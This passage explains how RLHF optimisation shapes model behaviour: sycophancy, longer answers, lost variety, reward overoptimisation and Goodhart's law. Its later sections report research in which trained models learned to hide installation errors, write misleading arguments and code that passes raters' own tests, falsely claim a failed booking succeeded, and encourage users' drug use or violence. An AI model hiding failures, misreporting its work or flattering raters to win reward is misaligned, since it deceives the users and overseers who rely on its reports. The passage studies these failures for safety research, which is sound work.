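Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply with "Are you sure?" In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user's stance and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

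These scores gave a positive tilt on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, slightly more often when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer. The three reward models gave similar fractions, so the larger ones were no safer. The other 60 to 70% of prompts tilted towards correction, and on those the theory predicts that optimising the same reward will make a model less sycophantic.

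Shapira and colleagues accept that the measured tilts may partly reflect the reward models' response to style, not just to agreement. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, and the supportive ones may have been more encouraging or less hedged. The study didn't control for length or strength of sentiment.

They then split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-$N$ selection to a Llama 3 model that had been through SFT. As $N$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative tilt. Some of this was bound to happen, because the same reward model supplied the tilt and picked the answers. However, the tilt came from answers that a different model was instructed to write, whereas the Llama model wrote its answers without such instructions. The average gap in one set of answers therefore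 predicted the direction of change in another, which the mathematics alone doesn't guarantee.

A public PPO-trained version of the same Llama model was more sycophantic than the SFT version over the full set of prompts. The PPO run's reward may not have had the same tilts that Shapira and colleagues measured, but even with identical tilts, a minority of prompts can raise overall sycophancy when most prompts tilt towards correction. Suppose that 35% of prompts have a tilt of +0.5 and the base policy agrees on them 30% of the time, while the other 65% have a tilt of −0.5 and it agrees on them only 5% of the time. At $\beta = 2$, agreement rises by 24 points in the first group and falls by 3 in the second, so overall agreement rises from 14% to 20%. Counting positive tilts therefore predicts a model's overall sycophancy poorly unless we also know how often the base policy agrees on each kind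 of prompt.

### Length

The trait $g$ can also be a quantity, such as the number of tokens in an answer. The same formula then gives the change in average length, and the average increases whenever longer answers tend to have more weight.

Early RLHF models learned to write longer responses. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. The correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. During PPO, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

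To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the team grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain on WebGPT remained when length was controlled for in this way, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure was probably higher because the answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

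The team then replaced the reward model with a score based on length alone. According to simulated annotators built from OpenAI models, the resulting policy beat the SFT model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Even if the simulated annotators favour length, that can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT gave longer text than training on length did (141 tokens against 118), yet those answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive writing. This fits the covariance result, in which a reward for length also raises whatever else the base policy's long answers tend to contain.

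The predicted effect of $\beta$ was less reliable. Tripling the KL penalty, which divides $\beta$ by three, cut the average length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, but barely changed it on the other two datasets, from 257 to 250 on Stack and from 94 to 97 on RLCD. The experiments also used small models and reward models from 2023, so the share of improvement that came from length is weak evidence about current systems.

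### Loss of variety

Models trained on feedback also tend to keep giving similar answers, an effect often called mode collapse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked such models to choose at random among equally likely options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same option.

Variety is a property of the whole distribution of answers, but a reward model scores answers one at a time, so it can't reward a policy for telling a different joke on each occasion. This alone doesn't explain why variety is lost. If ten jokes have the same reward, the ideal solution multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. For variety among them to fall, something else must favour some of the jokes over others.

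Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters break it by preferring familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and tend to judge easily processed statements as truer. Zhang and colleagues measure an answer's familiarity by the log-probability that a pretrained model gives it. If the base policy supplies that probability, the reward is

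$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the answer does the task, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt and so cancels. Substituting this into the ideal solution turns the bias into an exponent:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha\beta}\; e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}$$

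Among equally good answers, training raises each base probability to a power greater than 1 and renormalises. If a base policy tells four equally funny jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, an exponent of 2 changes them to 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. With an exponent of 5, the first joke rises to 79% and the last falls almost to zero. The formula is only approximate for a normal pipeline, because the familiarity of a text depends on the pretrained model but optimisation starts from the fine-tuned one.

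To estimate $\alpha$, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so correctness could not explain why one seemed more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with probabilities from GLM 4.5.

The regression used the average log-probability per token, while the exponent uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so these numbers can't go straight into the exponent. But they also imply that if one answer was a standard deviation more typical than the other, its odds of being judged more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. The ideal solution raises that factor to the power $\beta$, so training would multiply the policy's odds of writing the more typical answer by about 2 at $\beta = 2$, and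 by at least 33 at $\beta = 10$.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more typical one may also be clearer, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. In a broader check of four datasets and five pretrained models, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6 to 61.7% of pairs. This is weaker evidence about human taste, because the check didn't control for correctness and GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets.

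Typicality bias also can't explain the whole loss. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tülu 3, a family of open models with published versions from each stage of training. On a scale where 100% is maximum variety, the pretrained model scored 45.4%, the model after SFT 20.8% and the model after DPO 10.8%. More than two-thirds of the drop came before the model was trained on any comparisons, although DPO then roughly halved what was left. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), however, cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the stage with the largest loss differs between model families, and some models are more varied than the human data they should match. The raters' bias is probably one cause among several. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't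 remove this bias, since a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would include their liking for the familiar.

Optimisation can reduce the variety in what a model writes by default much more than the variety it is able to produce. When Zhang and colleagues asked the DPO model directly for single poems, it kept less than a quarter of the pretrained model's variety. When they asked for five responses with their probabilities, the figure rose to about two-thirds.

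### What the idealisation leaves out

The theorems take the reward as given, so they predict which traits will spread but not whether the answers will improve. A real reward model can score unusual answers badly wrong, and the exponential magnifies these errors. The exponential formulas also assume that the policy reaches the exact optimum, but PPO runs stop after a limited number of steps and learn only from answers the policy samples. A trait that appears in one answer out of 10,000 has a definite growth rate in the formula, but the policy may never sample it in a short run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common in actual training runs.

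The ideal solution also treats each prompt separately, so a shift towards agreement on a question about muscle and fat has no effect on the answer to a question about tax. In a real network, the same weights produce both answers, so an update that makes the model more agreeable on one prompt can make it more agreeable on others, including those where the reward favours correction.

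## What happens as optimisation pressure rises?

As training optimises more strongly for a reward model's score, the language model's answers usually improve at first. Their quality then levels off and falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), light optimisation against a reward model produced summaries of Reddit posts that human labellers liked better. With heavier optimisation the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

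This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy really has become better at earning reward, but the reward no longer tracks what people want.

### A reward model in place of people

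Tracing the whole curve with human raters is expensive, because every point needs many fresh judgements of a new policy's answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of the raters. Their GPT-3 models are far weaker than current ones, but later work still uses their method and curves.

The team took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" model and defined its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-$N$, and tracked the gold score, which the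 optimisation never used.

The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the base policy, and found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constant $a$ reflects how much quality the policy gains early on, and $b$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both values depend on the method and the proxy. The team found the curves by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory, but the best-of-$N$ curve, which they chose using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, then predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

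The peak is where the slope is zero. The slope is $a - 2bd$ for best-of-$N$ and $a - b - b\ln d$ for reinforcement learning. The examples in the table use made-up constants.

| | Best-of-$N$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is back to zero | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |
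| Example constants | $a = 1$, $b = 0.2$ | $a = 1$, $b = 0.4$ |
| Peak in the example | 1.25 at $d = 2.5$ (KL 6.25) | 1.79 at $d = 4.48$ (KL 20.1) |
| Gain back to zero in the example | $d = 5$ (KL 25) | $d = 12.2$ (KL 148) |

To place a best-of-$N$ result on its curve, we need its KL divergence. It is the average logarithm of the selection factor from the previous section, $N\,U^{N-1}$, over the selected answers, among which $\ln U$ averages $-1/N$. So

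$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives a divergence of 1.84 for $N = 16$ and 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$. The peak in the example corresponds to about 1,400 draws, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound. The bound is close to the true divergence when the base policy rarely writes the same answer twice. If a prompt has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however large $N$ becomes.

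### What moves the peak?

Larger proxies postponed the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Small changes in $b$ have a large effect on the peak. With $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.1 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

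In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

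KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because the gold score's rise and fall both took much more KL divergence with PPO than with best-of-$N$. When the team plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO's gold score peaked higher.

Developers can also refit the reward model during training. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant and the distances from each round add up, splitting a run into $k$ rounds with a new reward model in each adds $b\,d \ln k$ to the final gold score, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found roughly this pattern in simulations with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

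### Why does the curve turn?

Part of the answer is that optimisation selects for errors. Write the proxy score as true quality plus an error. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, so a search for high scores finds both. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Then the expected quality of an answer with proxy score $s$ is

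$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 points are error. The proxy overstates the gain, but expected quality still rises whenever the score does. Independent normal errors therefore can't explain why quality falls.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Suppose the training comparisons contained no answers over 300 words, and the longer answer was always better. The proxy may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces 900-word answers that are worse for the extra length, but the proxy still scores them highly. On this reading, ordinary noise lowers $a$, and the failure on unfamiliar answers accounts for most of $b$. The team didn't expect that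 their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they caution that their curves may not hold for models that can.

#### The geometric account

Quality can fall even when the proxy's error is small and fixed and every answer is familiar. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows this by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and average reward increases steadily in one direction across it. The true reward and the proxy each have such a direction, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree.

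For example, a prompt might have three possible answers: A is clear and correct, B is correct but padded, and C is wrong. Their true rewards are 3, 2 and 0, but their proxy rewards, which slightly favour padding, are 2, 3 and 0. The possible policies form a triangle with one answer at each corner, and the directions in which the two rewards rise fastest are about 38 degrees apart.

Start in the middle, with each answer equally likely and an average true reward of 1.67. Moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest mostly takes probability away from C, so true reward rises as well. When C's probability reaches zero, the policy is at the edge of the triangle, with A at 40% and B at 60%, and true reward is 2.4. The only way to raise the proxy now is to move along the edge from A to B, and true reward falls to 2.0. The two rewards agreed while there was an obviously bad answer to remove,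 and they conflict over what is left. (The KL-penalised solution takes a curved path through the same triangle, and its true reward also rises and then falls.)

With more actions and situations, the solid has many faces, and each time the policy reaches a face it changes direction and may start to lose true reward. The risk grows as optimisation continues and is smaller when the angle between the rewards is small. Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial problems, such as finding a path across a grid, with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

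The account assumes a finite problem, fixed rewards and an optimiser that roughly follows the steepest path. If a developer also knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, a stopping rule can guarantee that true reward never falls. The rule is cautious, and in the experiments it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. For a language model, the space has far too many dimensions to map, and estimating the angle between a reward model and human preferences would require more human judgements.

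#### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty protects quality when the proxy contains errors depends on how rare extreme errors are. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score while its KL divergence from the base policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

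A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the base model if it very occasionally writes a vastly overrated answer. Suppose the scores of base answers have a heavy tail, with a $1/t^3$ chance of scoring above $t$. Only one base answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. A new policy that writes such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 or more, and the KL divergence is only about $0.01 \ln(0.01/10^{-9})$, or 0.16. If the policy instead writes answers that score above a million, but only once in 100,000 answers, the average still rises by at least 10 and the divergence drops to about 0.0003.

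This stops working with a light tail. If the chance of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same two policies have KL divergences of about 10, because extreme answers start out so rare that making them even slightly common requires a large divergence.

The heavy-tailed policy writes ordinary answers nearly all the time. If true quality is light-tailed, the policy's average quality is therefore no better than the base policy's, despite its enormous proxy score. The penalty fails because it grows with changes in probability, and this policy changes the probabilities very little.

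The result requires errors to be heavy-tailed, but not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but don't claim that training would usually find them. More reassuringly, they also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit as the optimisation strength $\beta$ increases.

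One study tested whether reward scores have a heavy tail in practice, using two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked approximately normal on text written by a Llama chat model. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found nothing worth exploiting. Writing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

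If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails instead, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but it varies widely for middling answers and is absent for the rest. Extreme scores then go almost entirely to middling answers, even though neither quality nor error is heavy-tailed.

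El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether overoptimising is useless for the true goal or harmful to it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error is independent of quality and finds that the relationship between them matters too. In one of its cases, large errors tend to occur when quality is low, and quality then falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a light tail alone does not guarantee safety. For current reward models, the better-supported explanation for falling quality is that errors grow as answers get worse.

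### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it still overoptimises. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons, and varied how far each let the policy move from the starting model. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, and used this in place of a gold score.

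Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the KL constraint was weak, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse, before the model had seen any comparison twice. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, so longer responses can't be the whole cause.

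The reinforcement learning curve $d(a - b\ln d)$ fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$N$ curve, fitted about as well. The experiment is good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but weak evidence for any particular formula.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that the comparisons don't cover. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of answers that appear in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss is lowest whenever those two are equally likely. A policy that splits its answers evenly between them achieves this, but so does one that nearly always writes the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a toy version of text generation,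 the team found that all three methods moved probability onto answers outside the data. PPO at least uses the reward model to score any new answers the policy produces. The two kinds of training can therefore produce the same curve for partly different reasons.

### How far do the comparisons let a policy go?

Gao and colleagues showed that more comparisons help, but found no simple rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, proposes one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain in true reward is at most

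$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. A policy within a KL divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even when optimised against the true reward, because it can't put enough probability on the best answers. The other limit comes from the data, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The model assumes that each answer's reward is independent of the others, so the comparisons carry no information about answers outside them. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$ answers, and the best of $n$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean.

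The limits meet when $K$ equals $\ln(1 + 2pM)$. Below that value, the policy misses some of the available gain. Above it, increasing $K$ further can't improve the best achievable result and risks fitting the policy to the proxy's errors.

When $p = 1\%$ and there are 10,000 comparisons, the limits meet at a KL divergence of 5.3, and the gain is at most 3.26 standard deviations. With 100,000 comparisons, they meet at 7.6, and the maximum gain is 3.90, only 20% higher. The number of best-of-$N$ draws that the data can support grows much faster, roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, because the KL divergence of best-of-$N$ is roughly $\ln N - 1$. In this example, the number of draws rises from about 550 to about 5,400.

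The team tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 300 comparisons on each of up to 1,000 prompts, giving datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied the proxies to new prompts and recorded, for each dataset size, the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimisation.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The peaks also grew slowly with the larger proxies and when the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The exact form of this growth is less certain. A line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when the labels were noisy, although $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit significantly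 better for both larger proxies. The two are hard to tell apart because $\ln M$ only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

These fits test how high the peak is. A developer needs to know where it lies to decide when to stop, and the rule for that rests mainly on the theory. The team also found each peak using the gold score, which a developer doesn't have. The fraction $p$ is an idealisation that nobody has measured. Because the larger datasets also contained more prompts, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. The team also selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, rather than training a policy. PPO uses KL divergence much less efficiently, so a KL limit that suits best-of-$N$ could stop a PPO run far too early.

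### What can a gold model tell us about people?

Nearly all measurements of overoptimisation rely on a gold model because, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains, human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide numerical scores throughout a training run. A gold model can score every answer at every step, so researchers can vary the size of the proxy or the dataset and see the effect clearly. This makes it useful for studying what happens when a learned reward imperfectly copies the judge that labelled its data.

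An experiment with a gold model is less reliable as a guide to how much optimisation real raters' data can support. The gold model is a neural network, often from the same family as the proxy, and may make the same errors. Researchers usually make it much larger than the proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this size difference imitates the fact that human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture fully, but researchers can only guess how much larger the gold model should be to resemble people. The KL divergence at which the gold model's score peaks in one of these experiments therefore shouldn't serve as a limit for training on human data.

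Real raters are also inconsistent, and this affects the result. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models to simulate raters. Although a single GPT-4 rater agreed with people 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (66%), its results for overoptimisation were qualitatively different from those of human raters. To reproduce the human pattern, the team used 13 different simulated raters and reversed a quarter of their choices at random.

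Human data confirm that a gap opens between the proxy and human approval. Besides the summaries that labellers came to dislike, Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, a policy's further gains on one model stopped carrying over to the other. This test can reveal errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not a bias shared by both.

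A gold model has the same limitation in a stronger form, because the experiment defines its score as true quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people intend, including cases where labellers choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. If a gold model has learned from its raters to score flattery highly, a policy that becomes more flattering will seem to improve throughout training, and its gold score may never start to fall.

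## What is learned when raters can be misled or flattered?

When people start to dislike the answers while the proxy score keeps rising, that is a warning sign of overoptimisation. The sign is missing when people are mistaken about the answers. Even if a reward model predicted their approval perfectly, training would still teach the policy to do whatever wins approval, including hiding its failures and telling users what they hope to hear.

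### When raters see only part of the work

A language model acting as an agent may run hundreds of commands, but the person rating it sees only a log or a final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches in this situation. It assumes that raters care about what really happened but have to infer it from what they see. They judge a log by the average value of the events that could have produced it, weighted by how likely they think each is. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with this perceived value in place of the true one. If the same events always produce the same log, a reward model given unlimited comparisons learns the perceived value, and RLHF then trains the policy to raise it.

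Suppose an agent has to install a program, and half its attempts fail. A successful install is worth 6 to the user, and not trying is worth 0. A failure with a visible error message is worth −2. The agent can also switch error messages off, but a failure the user doesn't know about is worth −4, because it causes trouble later.

Raters judge successes and visible errors correctly. After a hidden failure, the log contains no trace of the program, just as if the agent had never tried to install it. If the rater thinks a silent log conceals a failure with probability $p$, the rater values the log at $-4p$. At $p = 0.2$ that is −0.8, which is higher than the −2 for a visible error message.

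| Agent's choice | True average value | Average reward if $p = 0.2$ | Average reward if $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with error messages on | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Install with error messages off | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Don't install | 0 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

Hiding errors earns more than reporting them whenever $p$ is below 0.5. With $p = 0.2$, the optimal policy multiplies the base policy's odds of hiding errors rather than reporting them by $e^{0.6\beta}$. If the base policy always tries to install the program and switches error messages off 5% of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta = 5$ switches them off 51% of the time. The example simplifies one by Lang and colleagues. In their simulation of the original, the agent switched from hiding errors to reporting them exactly where the theory predicted.

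Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure. An outcome's overestimation error is the amount by which its perceived value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its perceived value falls below its true value, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its perceived value are both higher than those of the policy with the highest true value. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.6. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

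A policy shows *overjustification* if it has less underestimation error than the truly best policy but a lower true value. This can happen when raters are too suspicious. Suppose a successful install normally leaves nothing in the log, and a rater who sees nothing thinks there is only a 50% chance that it happened. The rater then scores a success worth 6 as 3. A long log that proves the success but wastes the user's time might reduce the true value to 5, but the rater would give it the full 5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

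They prove that a policy that maximises the learned reward must show at least one of these failures if its true value is below the best possible. For any outcome, perceived value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. The policy that RLHF favours has a higher perceived value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The result also covers DPO. Because the comparison is with the best possible policy, a model can show deceptive inflation and still be more useful than it was before training.

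If raters knew exactly how often the agent hid errors, and reasoned perfectly, their judgements would be right on average. But they would have to keep revising $p$ as training changed the agent. Lang and colleagues also built the raters' beliefs into the reward model. This recovered the best policy in three of four toy tests. In the fourth, several sets of true values fitted the feedback equally well, and the agent still hid its errors.

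### Convincing people who have little time

Raters can also have all the relevant material but too little time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real people and two models of about 7 billion parameters. One model answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. The other wrote Python programs.

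For the reading task, the team trained with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded a program for passing the dataset's two simplest tests. In a pilot study, raters had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose. The last two columns of the table cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show how convincing its mistakes were.

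| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters took as much care as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, and raters could easily find its error. The later program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests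 but all of the rater's own.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of their wrong outputs rose much less than it did under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the mistakes more convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presents its set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward model scored each argument without seeing the passage, and the policy saw only a short extract. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the extracts lacked the information needed to identify the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original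 code, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer Llama model that had to justify its answer before giving it, and supplied the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. PPO now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the change of model or prompt also mattered, although they attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text.

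The critique tested one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defends the limited information as realistic for human evaluation.

People in the 2024 study did accept more wrong answers, and the critique doesn't change that. But the reading experiments mostly show what happens when training can't improve correctness. If the reward model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, correct answers earn no more reward on average, and persuasiveness is one of the few things training can still improve. It is still unclear how often RLHF has this effect when both the language model and the reward model have the information they need.

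### Users who reward the wrong answer

A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but it often knows a good deal about its users, whose messages can reveal what they would reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. In each round they trained the model with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and then collected ratings of the updated model's answers.

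In one setting, the assistant's booking tool failed, but the simulated users couldn't see this and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned an error. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, much as the agent in the installation example learned to hide its failures. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use, violence or theft. On political questions, it learned to agree with extreme views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

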